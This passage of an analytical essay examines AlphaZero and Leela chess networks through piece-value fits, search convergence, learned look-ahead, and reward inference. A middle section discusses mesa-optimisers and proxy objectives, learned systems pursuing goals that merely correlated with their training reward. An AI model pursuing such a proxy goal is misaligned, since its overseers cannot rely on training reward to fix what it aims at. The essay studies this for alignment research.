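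The estimated value of a rook fell from 5.63 pawns to 4.76. One plausible reason is that a single extra pawn wins more endings when the defender can't escape through stalemate. If a pawn is worth more, every other piece is worth fewer pawns. This can explain at most part of the drop, because it would reduce all the values by the same proportion, and the rook's value fell 15%, while the queen's and bishop's fell about 6% each and the knight's 3%.

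Some of the drop in the rook's value may be noise. Tomašev and colleagues give no error bars, and they describe the values for this variant as similar to the classical ones. Human systems value a rook at 4.5 to 5.5 pawns, so the classical estimate of 5.63 is already high. The rook is worth less than that in all nine variants, including those that hardly affect it. In No castling, its value falls to 5.02 even though games are scored the same way.

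The rule also had little effect on results. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports 2.4% fewer draws than in classical chess at one second per move, and 0.8% fewer at one minute. Stalemate ended 37.2% of decisive games at the faster speed, but Tomašev and colleagues say this figure is inflated because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate.

A more basic problem is that the fall in the rook's value can't show by itself that anything inside the network changed, because Tomašev and colleagues fitted the piece weights to results under the new scoring. Even if the program had played exactly the same games as before, relabelling the stalemates as wins would have changed those weights.

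### What the fitted weights measure

This difficulty applies to the other variants too, because the fit never uses the network's activations or value estimates. *Comments on piece values*, a Lichess blog post, shows how far such weights can be from anything the player encodes. In its experiment, the chess engine Stockfish played with a completely random evaluation function but an intact search, and piece values were estimated from the results of its games. A knight came out at 1.83 pawns, a bishop at 2.18, a rook at 3.56 and a queen at 5.09. These values are too low, but their order is right, even though the evaluation contained no information about the pieces.

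Queens helped this engine win even though its evaluation gave them no value. The search could still find a checkmate within its range, and a side with more pieces has more ways to give one. Smith also reports earlier experiments in which a deep search over random evaluations played far better than a program that chose moves at random. This is probably because the best of thirty random numbers is usually higher than the best of five, so the search tends to steer towards positions where its own side has many moves. A program can therefore play as if it valued mobility even when nobody has rewarded mobility and its evaluation function doesn't measure it.

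The king is the opposite case. In *Finding the value of pieces*, an earlier post in the same series, the fitted values for chess are close to the textbook ones, but the king's is exactly 0, whereas Shannon's formula gave it 200. Each side always has one king, so the difference in the number of kings never varies and can't help predict the result. A fitted weight measures only how much a count adds to a prediction, so it can be zero even for the piece on which the whole game depends. When the follow-up post added a capturable piece that moves like a king, its estimated value was a little over three pawns.

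The unit of measurement causes a separate problem. All the values for the chess variants are in pawns, and the variants with the largest changes are the ones that alter what a pawn can do. If we divide by the value of a knight instead, the picture changes:

| Value in knights | Classical | Torpedo | Pawn-sideways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pawn | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rook | 1.85 | 1.59 | 1.66 |
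| Queen | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.29 |

Measured in knights, the queen gains slightly in both variants, so it would be wrong to say that AlphaZero came to value queens less. Most of the queen's apparent decline comes from a rise in the value of the pawn. This still fits the instrumental account, since the pieces whose moves changed are the ones whose value changed most.

Extra material might cause wins or merely accompany them. In human games, a stronger player is more likely both to get ahead on material and to win, so Pav corrects for the players' ratings. In self-play the two sides are equally strong, but the side ahead on material may also have better-placed pieces, and a model that counts only pieces will attribute the effect of both advantages to material. Some leads are also about to be lost to a capture. When Pav left out positions in which the next move was a capture, the estimated values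 of knights and queens rose by about a third.

A more direct approach is to remove a piece and measure how much the evaluation changes. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PAWN*, using Stockfish 17 on more than half a million positions from grandmaster games. A knight was worth 3.29 pawns and a bishop 3.54, close to the usual values, but a rook was worth only 3.77 and a queen 5.14. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because Stockfish calibrates its evaluation to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Since version 15.1, according to its release notes, an evaluation of +1 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, rather than an advantage of one pawn. Losing a knight already makes defeat likely, so losing a queen instead can't make the expected result proportionally worse.

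Tang and colleagues also trained a network to predict these values from the position. For a black bishop on the same square in two different games, it predicted 4.53 points where White's pawns blocked the bishop and 9.50 where the bishop supported an attack. The rules, engine and type of piece were the same in both cases, so a measure that gave every bishop a fixed value would have produced the same number for both.

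This comparison also avoids a limitation of the variant experiments, in which Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network for every set of rules. Each network had a million training steps to learn what a queen was worth in its own game. Retraining under a new objective can be a test in its own right, but it doesn't show how an existing network would respond to a change. If the classical network valued queens apart from their help in winning, training a different network on Torpedo would not reveal it.

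## Does anything in AlphaZero have winning as its goal?

Calling material a means to winning assumes that something in AlphaZero aims at winning. The rules of chess score only wins, draws and losses, but the trained program doesn't necessarily pursue wins. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what people or training have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap, for example, is designed to keep water in a bottle but doesn't itself optimise for anything. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally through options, such as moves or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They admit that no general and precise definition exists, but theirs is useful here because we can ask of each part of AlphaZero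 whether it searches and how it scores what it finds.

### Four candidates

The value estimate, v, is the easiest to rule out. It predicts the game's outcome but doesn't compare options or choose between them, and its loss rewards accuracy rather than high values. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training a model purely to predict reward favours accurate predictions even where an inaccurate one would have led to better behaviour.

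The move-proposing part of the network, p, can choose moves without search. But it is trained to match the search's move choices, and wins affect it only through those choices. Nothing in AlphaZero's design makes p compare outcomes. Training might have produced such a comparison inside the network anyway, and researchers have looked for one in Leela.

The network and the tree search together fully meet the definition. The search compares moves by score, following a procedure that DeepMind's programmers wrote. It also represents winning explicitly by scoring checkmate exactly, but for most positions it relies on v. Sandmann and colleagues describe a small optional term in Leela's engine that favours shorter wins, which was on in both the self-play settings and the default match settings they used. So even the part of the system with the best claim to a goal scores moves by a combination of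 measures.

The fourth candidate is the training process, which searches through possible network weights for those with a low loss. People sometimes say that self-play training maximises wins, but no term in the loss rises with wins, and the total reward can't change. Every decisive game gives +1 to one side and −1 to the other, so a million games between beginners and a million games between masters both add up to zero. Play improves because the search looks for moves that are better for whichever side is to move, and training then shifts p towards them. The pressure towards winning enters training through the search. (On one causal definition of agency, a network with frozen weights is not an agent at all, which would rule out v and p without any inspection.)

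### The dispute between Turner and Gwern

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, disagreed about the combined system in online comments. Turner had argued in an earlier essay that we shouldn't assume a trained agent optimises the reward it was trained with. Gwern considered AlphaZero an obvious counterexample, because it plans.

Turner replied that AlphaZero learns to estimate positions from a reward signal and then searches over those estimates. Such a system need not aim at the reward and could instead pursue something that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner conceded that a search that scores finished games by their actual reward does optimise reward, and that reward would be AlphaZero's target if most of its power came from searching over exact results, but did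 not think that was the case.

Gwern argues that tree search converges on the true result as the tree grows, that the network is only a cache of answers such a search has already worked out, and that more search and more training remove any errors in the cache. Gwern adds that tree-search programs in Go give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, which a program that maximized territory would not do.

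Turner lists winning as something other than the reward. In AlphaZero, the reward is a number that the code assigns to a finished game, and winning is the event on the board that normally earns it. Suppose someone edited the code so that checkmate scored −1 for the side that gives it, but left the network unchanged. Near the end of a game, the search would reach finished positions and steer towards being mated. In the opening, it would reach no finished positions, so the new reward would have no influence, and the network's record of past results would still guide the program towards positions that used to lead to wins.

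### What convergence assumes

At each position in its tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of this expression, which Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, set out for AlphaZero:

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of all evaluations below the move, P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that went on to try this move, and c is a constant. While the search ignores a move, n stays the same and N grows, so the second term eventually outweighs any difference in Q. As long as P is above zero, the search keeps returning to every move, and in a finite game it eventually reaches every possible ending. A move that stays worse than the best one by a gap Δ receives about cP√N/Δ visits, a shrinking share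 of N. The network's early estimates therefore lose their influence and the averages approach the exact results, so Gwern is right about the limit.

AlphaZero's training search stops at 800 simulations, far short of the limit. If c is 1.5, and the network gives the winning move a probability of 1% and a value that stays 0.5 below that of its top move, the winning move gets its first visit after about 1,100 simulations, its tenth after 110,000 and its hundredth after 11 million.

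Another problem with the convergence result is that it holds for any network that gives every legal move some probability, including one with random weights or one trained to maximise captures. With unlimited search, all of them would play perfect chess. So the result describes what the search procedure would do with unlimited time, and is no evidence of what a particular trained network adds to it.

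### What a finite search leaves to the estimate

If a share ρ of the simulations through a move end in a finished game, the average for that move is:

Q = ρ z̄ + (1 − ρ) v̄

Here z̄ is the average exact result, and v̄ is the average value estimate for the unfinished positions. In the opening, ρ is practically zero. Turner's condition is that most of the power should come from search over exact results. This roughly means that ρ must be large, which it isn't for most of a chess game.

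Random errors in v partly cancel in the average. An error that always leans the same way does not. Suppose a network overrates material, so that its estimate is the true expected result plus 0.03 for every pawn's worth of material its side is ahead. White can sacrifice the queen for an attack or keep it:

| White's choice | True expected result | Material lead | Value estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
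| Sacrifice the queen | 0.70 | −8 | 0.46 |
| Keep the queen | 0.50 | +1 | 0.53 |

With no finished games in the tree, the program keeps the queen. A different program, with perfectly accurate forecasts and the goal of "result plus 0.03 per pawn", would do the same here and in every similar position. A systematic error acts like a different goal when it favours the same kind of position every time, is large enough to change which move ranks best, and the search doesn't get far enough to correct it.

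The two programs behave differently once the search goes deeper. The error enters Q only through unfinished positions, so it shrinks as ρ grows. If the finished games average out to the true expected result, the mistaken program switches to the sacrifice once more than about 26% of its simulations reach the end. A program whose rule for scoring finished games included material would keep counting material at any depth. A preference that fades with more search therefore looks more like a mistaken belief than a goal of the combined system. The preference could still come from a goal of something inside the network, since the search would correct for that too.

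Some measurements of this correction exist for Leela. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on their 8,648 puzzles, in which the network alone drops a winning move, with different limits on how many positions it could search:

| Search limit (positions) | Puzzles in which the engine plays the winning move |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
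| 2,048 | 99.1% |

This is good evidence for Gwern's claim that search corrects the network, and the correction takes far fewer simulations than the convergence argument would need. But much of it seems to come from the value estimate rather than from exact results. In nearly all of these puzzles v already favoured the winning move, so the search only needed v to outweigh p.

The exceptions are the cases that matter for Turner's argument. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it missed the winning move in 49 puzzles, or 0.6%. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost, and the search visited that move few times. Stockfish confirmed that the move wins in all 49. A training search can therefore fail to correct errors in v, even though it typically ran for more than 800 visits on these puzzles. The 0.6% rate probably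 doesn't carry over to chess in general, because the researchers chose puzzles whose winning line the network handled correctly once it had begun. The 49 cases also don't show that the errors lean in one direction, which they would have to do to resemble a goal.

### Is the network a cache, and does training correct it?

The comparison with a cache fits p better than v, because p learns to reproduce the search's visits, while v learns from the results of whole games. Unlike a real cache, which returns nothing for a question it hasn't stored, a network returns an answer for every position, including positions unlike any that a search has examined. That answer can also differ from the one the search would give. On the puzzles above, the training search would have put nearly all its visits on the winning move, but the network's median probability for that move was only 15.9%.

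Gwern expects training to remove such errors over time. Grupen and colleagues tested something close to this by training AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to compare v with the true value of every legal position. The program soon played perfectly, but its value estimates were badly wrong in many positions, with some squared errors above 3.5 out of a possible 4. An error that large means v was below −0.87 in a won position or above 0.87 in a lost one.

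The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training. Good play makes this worse, because a program that avoids a kind of position gets no results from it to train v on. Grupen and colleagues also found positions where p chose a winning move while v predicted a loss. The loss function scores the two outputs separately and doesn't require them to agree. The search kept these problems from showing in the program's games.

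Errors in positions that never occur in self-play do no harm there, and one could defend Gwern's view on that ground. But an opponent or an unusual starting position can lead the program into those positions. A program that aims at winning and one that aims at something that correlated with winning in the past would also be most likely to play differently in unfamiliar positions.

Longer training would help if it reached perfect play. Gwern argues that in a deterministic game such as Othello, all agents must converge on the same optimal solution. Turner doubts that results about the limit of training apply to the systems people build. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) gives this doubt some support. It reports that standard AlphaZero played strongly but not perfectly in Connect Four and Chomp, where exact solutions allow every move to be checked. Turner also argues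 that even perfect play wouldn't settle what happens inside the network, because many different settings of its weights can produce the same optimal play, some by modelling the game and some by rules of thumb.

On balance, it is reasonable to say that the combined program aims at winning, because its search scores wins exactly and its estimates predict them. Gwern's argument supports this for the program as a whole but not for the network alone, and Turner is right that the network's estimates decide most moves at real search budgets. Neither Gwern nor Turner shows that AlphaZero's errors add up to a different goal, such as capturing pieces.

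### Learned optimisers and proxy objectives

Turner's suggestion that a system might pursue a past correlate of reward has a more precise counterpart in Hubinger and colleagues. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the network it produces might be one too. They call this a mesa-optimiser, and the objective by which it ranks its own options a mesa-objective; "learned optimiser" is a plainer name. Training selects such a network for what it does and never inspects its objective. If π_θ is the behaviour of a network with weights θ, and the network picks the best behaviour by its own lights, then:

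θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

O_base is the training objective, and O_mesa is the learned objective. O_mesa affects the outer line only through the behaviour it produces, so any learned objective that produces equally good behaviour in training scores equally well on O_base.

In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. They call "reach something red" a proxy for "reach a door". Both goals earn the same reward, and only a maze with blue doors would distinguish them. In another example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. The timing shows that the reward depends on the lamp, but an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light, so training can't favour either.

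One reason to expect a network to pursue proxies for winning is that they take less computation. Training has already selected what to pursue, so the network doesn't have to work it out each time. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution: a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without calculating how the injury would affect the chances of having children decades later. They suggest that limits on computing time make learned optimisers less likely to arise, but make proxy objectives more likely in those that do.

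A 15-layer chess network does a fixed amount of computation per position, so in most positions it can't follow a line all the way to mate. If it looks ahead at all, it has to stop somewhere and evaluate the position it has reached by some standard other than mate, much as Shannon's program had to. Material or king safety could serve as that proxy objective.

AlphaZero's design may make a learned optimiser less likely, because its programmers already supplied a search. But Hubinger and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that a network able to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

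### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a Leela network with about 109 million parameters had learned to look ahead. They switched off the external search and used only the network's move probabilities, which are enough to reach a Lichess rating above 2600. This network had learned from games that an earlier Leela network played with search, rather than from its own games. The difference is small for most purposes, but it means the network was partly trained to imitate a system that looks ahead.

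They wanted positions in which rules of thumb fail, so they started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move, and kept the about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They count each side's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the player's second, after the opponent's reply.

The researchers' main tool was activation patching. They changed one detail of a position, such as the location of one piece, so that a different move became best. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced its activations at one square and one layer with those from the altered position. If the network then gives the right move a lower probability, the original activations at that square held information it was using. Patching tests whether the network uses information, which a linear probe alone can't do.

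The square where the third move would land mattered much more than most others. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares not involved in the change, the first move or the third move averaged only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues then traced how the information travels. In layer 12, one attention head (a component that passes information between squares) often carries it from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When they cut this single connection, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 (equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%) in more than 10% of the puzzles. Other heads pass information between squares according to how particular pieces move. When they stopped the matching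 heads from carrying information out of the third move's square, so that the network couldn't compute what the piece would do there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights.

These experiments follow a single line of play and don't show that the network compares several, as an optimiser would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network plays about half the time. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh is only faintly readable. Together the two studies are fairly strong evidence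 that the network represents future moves, uses them and compares at least two lines. But Cruz says the results can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. They also come from puzzles, where looking ahead helps most.

### When priors override the line

Puzzles collected by Sandmann and colleagues show that the network sometimes computes a winning line but doesn't play its first move. They selected these puzzles using Jenner and colleagues' filters, except that the network had to fail the puzzle. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the line had begun, so that an inability to find the follow-up couldn't explain the failure.

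They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and cutting the same connection in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the puzzles the network solves. The look-ahead therefore works much as usual, and something later overrides it. In 63.4% of the failures, the right move still ranked first until the last processing step of the last layer.

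The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning first move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture. This fits the later layers' preference for safety. When the researchers weakened that preference, the network solved most of these puzzles. On their general set of puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference also helps it solve some puzzles.

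### What does the look-ahead aim at?

None of the three studies measured how the network evaluates the position at the end of a line, which would identify its objective, but the puzzles allow a few conclusions. In one of Jenner and colleagues' examples, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. White finishes a knight down, so a look-ahead that only counted material would have rejected the line, but Leela plays it.

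The look-ahead could still be doing any of three things. It might estimate the chance of winning. It might work like Shannon's formula, with an enormous score for mate and a count of material everywhere else. Or it might predict which move a full search would visit most, as it was trained to do. In a puzzle with one clearly winning line, all three would usually pick out the same moves and pass through the same squares, so patching and probing would give the same results.

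Cruz found that the connection in layer 12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that don't. A Shannon-like rule would need separate machinery for mate, but a network that forecasts wins could also use one set of cues for mating attacks and another for everything else.

Whatever the look-ahead aims at, the overridden puzzles show that it doesn't always decide the move. In 45.6% of them, the line that the network dropped ends in checkmate, and about half of these are mates in two. Some of the replacement moves may also win, but more slowly. Still, v usually gave the dropped move a higher value, so it is hard to describe the network without search as choosing the move it expects to win most often. It looks more like a mixture of look-ahead and habit, and training has fitted their combined output to the choices of a search that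 does score wins.

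## Can moves or value estimates reveal an unknown objective?

Anyone with AlphaZero's training code can read its reward. Suppose instead that we have a strong chess program but no record of how its developers rewarded it. We can watch it play, and we may be able to read its value estimates. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Much of the theory concerns what even unlimited data can't determine about the reward, and a basic result deals with rewards for progress, such as capturing pieces.

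### Payments that cancel out

Learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts from a function Φ that gives every state a number, its potential. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward:

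F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In chess the discount factor γ can be 1, so the extra reward is just the change in Φ. Over a game with positions s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the changes add up to:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every position in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the terms for the first and last positions remain. If Φ is zero whenever the game is over, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every game from that starting position. Likewise, from any later position s, the remaining extra rewards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the player does. They shift the expected total for every legal move by the same amount, so they don't change which move is best.

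For chess, let Φ be 0.1 for each pawn's worth of material that the player is ahead, and zero once the game is over. Capturing a rook adds 0.5 to the player's reward, and losing a queen subtracts 0.9. The last move cancels the accumulated balance. A player who gives checkmate while a rook ahead has already received 0.5, and the mate adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 1. A player who gives checkmate while a queen behind has already lost 0.9, and the mate adds 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, again for a total of 1.

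An agent with this reward gets something at every capture, but it should sacrifice its queen in exactly the same positions as an agent rewarded only for the result. If both always find the best move and break ties in the same way, no one can tell them apart from records of their games.

Ng and colleagues proved their result for a single agent, but it also holds for two players. The shaping rewards add up to the same total in every finished game, whoever chose the moves. If Black's reward is always the negative of White's, shaping changes each side's total by a constant, so neither has a reason to play differently.

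The cancellation depends on penalising lost progress as well as rewarding gains. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. Suppose each step towards the goal earns 3 extra points, with no penalty for steps away. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 and −1, so going round in circles forever earns more than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm, whom the slides quote, saw this happen when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With a potential, the step back loses an extra 3 points and the pair earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

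Ng and colleagues also showed that F must have this form. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can change which behaviour is best in some environments, though it may be harmless in others.

Shaping shifts the expected total by the same amount for every way of playing, good or bad, so a plan that was second-best by 0.1 is still second-best by 0.1. Real programs don't always find the best move, but shaping gives no reason to expect the two agents to make different mistakes.

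Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, extended this to the learning process. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of value estimates, one for each action in each state, and corrects it after every step. One learner receives shaping rewards. Another receives none but starts with the same table plus Φ(s) added to every estimate for each state s. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts. Both learners also choose each action with the same probability if their choices depend only on differences between the estimates for a state, as in most common methods.

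In the chess example, rewarding a learner with 0.1 per pawn has the same effect as giving it no pawn reward and starting it with an estimate that an extra pawn is worth 0.1. The reward sounds like a desire and the estimate like a belief, but the learner's behaviour is identical at every stage of learning. AlphaZero doesn't use Q-learning, so this exact equivalence doesn't extend to it.

### Payments that the player keeps

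The moves can differ if the agent keeps its balance when the game ends. Its total is then the result plus 0.1 for each pawn's worth of its final material lead. Suppose the agent must choose between two plans in a made-up example without draws. Plan A wins 90% of games and leaves material level, while Plan B wins 85% and leaves the agent five pawns ahead.

| Plan | Expected result | Final lead | Total if the bonus cancels | Total if the agent keeps the bonus |
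| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 | 5 pawns | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |

An agent rewarded only for the game's result chooses A, and so does an agent whose bonus cancels out. An agent that keeps its bonus chooses B and wins five fewer games in every hundred.

Such a choice exposes the bonus only if the bonus is large enough. Plan B lowers the expected result by 0.1 and brings five pawns, so the agent prefers it only if each pawn is worth more than 0.02 to it. With a kept bonus of 0.01 per pawn, B is worth 0.75 and the agent chooses A, just as it would with no bonus. To detect the smaller bonus, we would need a choice in which gaining five pawns lowers the expected result by less than 0.05. We would also need to know what the agent expects from each plan, because an agent rewarded only for the result would choose B if it wrongly expected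 B to win 91% of games.

The opportunities are rarer still with a perfect player. For such a player, a move that spoils a win loses at least a full point. One side's material is worth at most 103 pawns (nine queens and the other original pieces), so a kept bonus of 0.004 per pawn can never outweigh the result and can only affect the choice between moves that lead to the same result. An observer would have to see which winning moves the player prefers, and a player with no bonus might prefer the same ones out of habit.

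### What value estimates add

If we can read the program's value estimates, they may separate agents whose moves are the same. A value function gives the total reward still to come. From a position s, the shaping rewards still to come add up to −Φ(s), so the shaped agent's value function is:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Here V is the value function of an agent that is rewarded only for the result. If both agents are three pawns ahead with an expected result of 0.6, the unshaped agent's value is 0.6. The shaped agent's value is 0.3, because it has already collected 0.3 for the pawns and will have to give that back.

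The Bellman equation allows a more general test. Rearranged, it becomes:

V(s) − E[V(s′)] = E[r(s, s′)]

The left side is the average fall in value over one step, and the right side is the average reward for that step. An agent rewarded only for the result receives nothing until the game ends. Until then, its value rises and falls as the game goes well or badly, but the average change is zero. If an agent receives a reward for a capture, its value afterward no longer includes that reward, so it drops by the same amount on average.

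The three-move ending from the start of the discussion, where White captures a rook in A, trades queens in B and gives checkmate in C, can serve as an example. Suppose that material is level in A and that no other lead changes hands. We can compare four agents that make these moves with the same probabilities as before but have different rewards:

- "Result only" earns the result and nothing else.
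- "Bonus cancelled" earns 0.5 for the rook and gives it back when the game ends.
- "Bonus kept" earns 0.5 for the rook and keeps it.
- "Bonus at the end" earns nothing for the capture, but its final reward is the result plus 0.1 for each pawn's worth of its lead.

| | Result only | Bonus cancelled | Bonus kept | Bonus at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value in A (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
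| Value in B (a rook ahead) | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| Value in C (a rook ahead) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Average value after White's move in A | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Average drop in A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value when mate is certain, a rook ahead | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Would give up wins for material | No | No | Yes | Yes |

White captures the rook half the time, so the average reward for the capture is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The value drops by exactly this amount for the two agents that earn a reward for capturing.

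This test needs more than single positions. In B and C, "result only" and "bonus kept" have the same values because no captures are left to earn a bonus. The test also needs the games in which White misses the capture. In games where White takes the rook, the value of "bonus kept" rises from 0.61 to 0.72, and the drop appears only when the missed captures are included.

A bigger gap in the test is that "bonus at the end" shows no drop either. Its total reward is the same as that of "bonus kept" in every game, so a player maximizing it would choose Plan B and give up wins for pawns. But all the reward arrives when the game ends, so at the capture its value behaves like a forecast of the result.

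Only values at the end of the game separate "bonus at the end" from "result only". Suppose mate on the next move is certain in two positions, one with level material and one with White a rook ahead. Under "result only", both positions have a value of 1, while under "bonus at the end" their values are 1 and 1.5. To tell whether an agent would trade wins for material, we have to sum the rewards a rook brings at the capture and at the end. Under "bonus cancelled" these are 0.5 and −0.5, so the rook earns nothing overall.

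The equation holds only for accurate values. Suppose that a network trained on results overrates material by 0.03 per pawn. Its estimate for B is 0.87 instead of 0.72, so the average after White's move in A is 0.435, and the value seems to rise by 0.075, as if White had to pay a fine for capturing. In general, an error e(s) changes the reward that we infer by:

e(s) − E[e(s′)]

This is the average effect of reward shaping with the potential −e. If the error disappears when the game ends, the value estimates alone can't distinguish a mistaken forecast from an extra reward that cancels out. The moves may help distinguish them, because an agent that receives the extra reward adds it to the value of the next position and still finds the best move, while the mistaken agent relies on the inflated estimate.

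The test is safest on positions from the program's ordinary games, because Grupen and colleagues found the worst errors in positions that rarely came up in training. The program should also play as it did when it learned its value estimates. If it searches for longer, it will win more often than those estimates predict, and the resulting rise in value could hide a small drop.

### What unlimited data leaves open

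In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even when the data is unlimited. They consider a single agent in an environment where the probabilities of each action's outcomes are fixed. Chess fits this description from White's side if Black always plays in the same way, since Black's replies then work like chance events.

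| Data | Rules out payments that cancel? | What else stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the best moves in every position | No | How much worse the other moves are |
| Choices of a player that makes costly mistakes less often | No | How a move's reward is divided among the possible replies |
| Total reward of every complete game | No, if Φ is zero at the start | Rewards in positions that can't arise |
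| Exact values of every move in every position | Yes | How a move's reward is divided among the possible replies |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of games | Yes | Rewards for impossible moves |

Even the total reward for every complete game can't reveal a bonus that cancels out by the end of the game. Comparing fragments of games can reveal it, because a fragment may end after the agent has collected the bonus but before it has given it back. This assumes that the person comparing the fragments judges the reward within each one, not how promising its last position looks.

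Mistakes turn out to be informative. Theorists call a player Boltzmann-rational if the probability of a move falls exponentially with its cost:

P(move) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Let β be 10. If the player is rewarded only for the result, Plan B is worth 0.1 less than Plan A, and the player chooses it 27% of the time. A kept bonus of 0.01 per pawn reduces the difference to 0.05, and the share rises to 38%. The bonus is too small to change which plan is best, but it changes how often the player chooses the worse one. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, because perfect comparisons show only which option is better, not by how much.

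To infer rewards from a player's mistakes, we have to know how the frequency of a mistake depends on how bad it is. In AlphaZero's search, the number of visits a move gets is roughly inversely proportional to how much worse it is than the best move, so someone who assumed that visits fall exponentially would infer the wrong rewards.

Uncertainty about an opponent's replies can hide differences between rewards. Suppose White offers a trade that Black accepts half the time. A reward of 0.2 if Black accepts and nothing otherwise has the same average as a reward of 0.1 either way, so White's values and moves are the same. Against an opponent who always accepts, the first reward would average 0.2 and the second 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the next state, then wherever the odds of reaching that state change, the values under the old odds put no limit on a move's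 average reward under the new ones. But if the reward depends only on the current state, the value function of a known way of playing determines the reward completely.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much is missing by counting. They study agents that earn a little extra for acting unpredictably and therefore play every move with some probability. If a task has n states with k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the agent's behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers correspond to the values of the n states, and once we know those, the reward follows:

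r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ sets how much reward the agent gets for being unpredictable. If λ is 0.1 and the agent chooses Plan A 73% of the time and Plan B 27%, then Plan A is worth 0.1 more in total than Plan B. The values are needed to work out how much of that difference comes now and how much comes later.

Moves and values together can therefore reveal an unknown objective, even though neither can alone. This is encouraging for programs like AlphaZero, which output both, but v must be accurate and describe the same play as the move probabilities. The argument applies unchanged to chess if the opponent is fixed.

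*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to continuous states and actions in tasks with a set number of steps. In a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero after the last step, and up to changes to the reward in situations that the agent never reaches. A bonus that the agent keeps is not shaping of this kind, so in principle the agent's moves contain enough information to detect it. In practice, the evidence would have to come from games in which winning and gaining material require different moves, and the agent may seldom play such games.

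### Agents that plan badly

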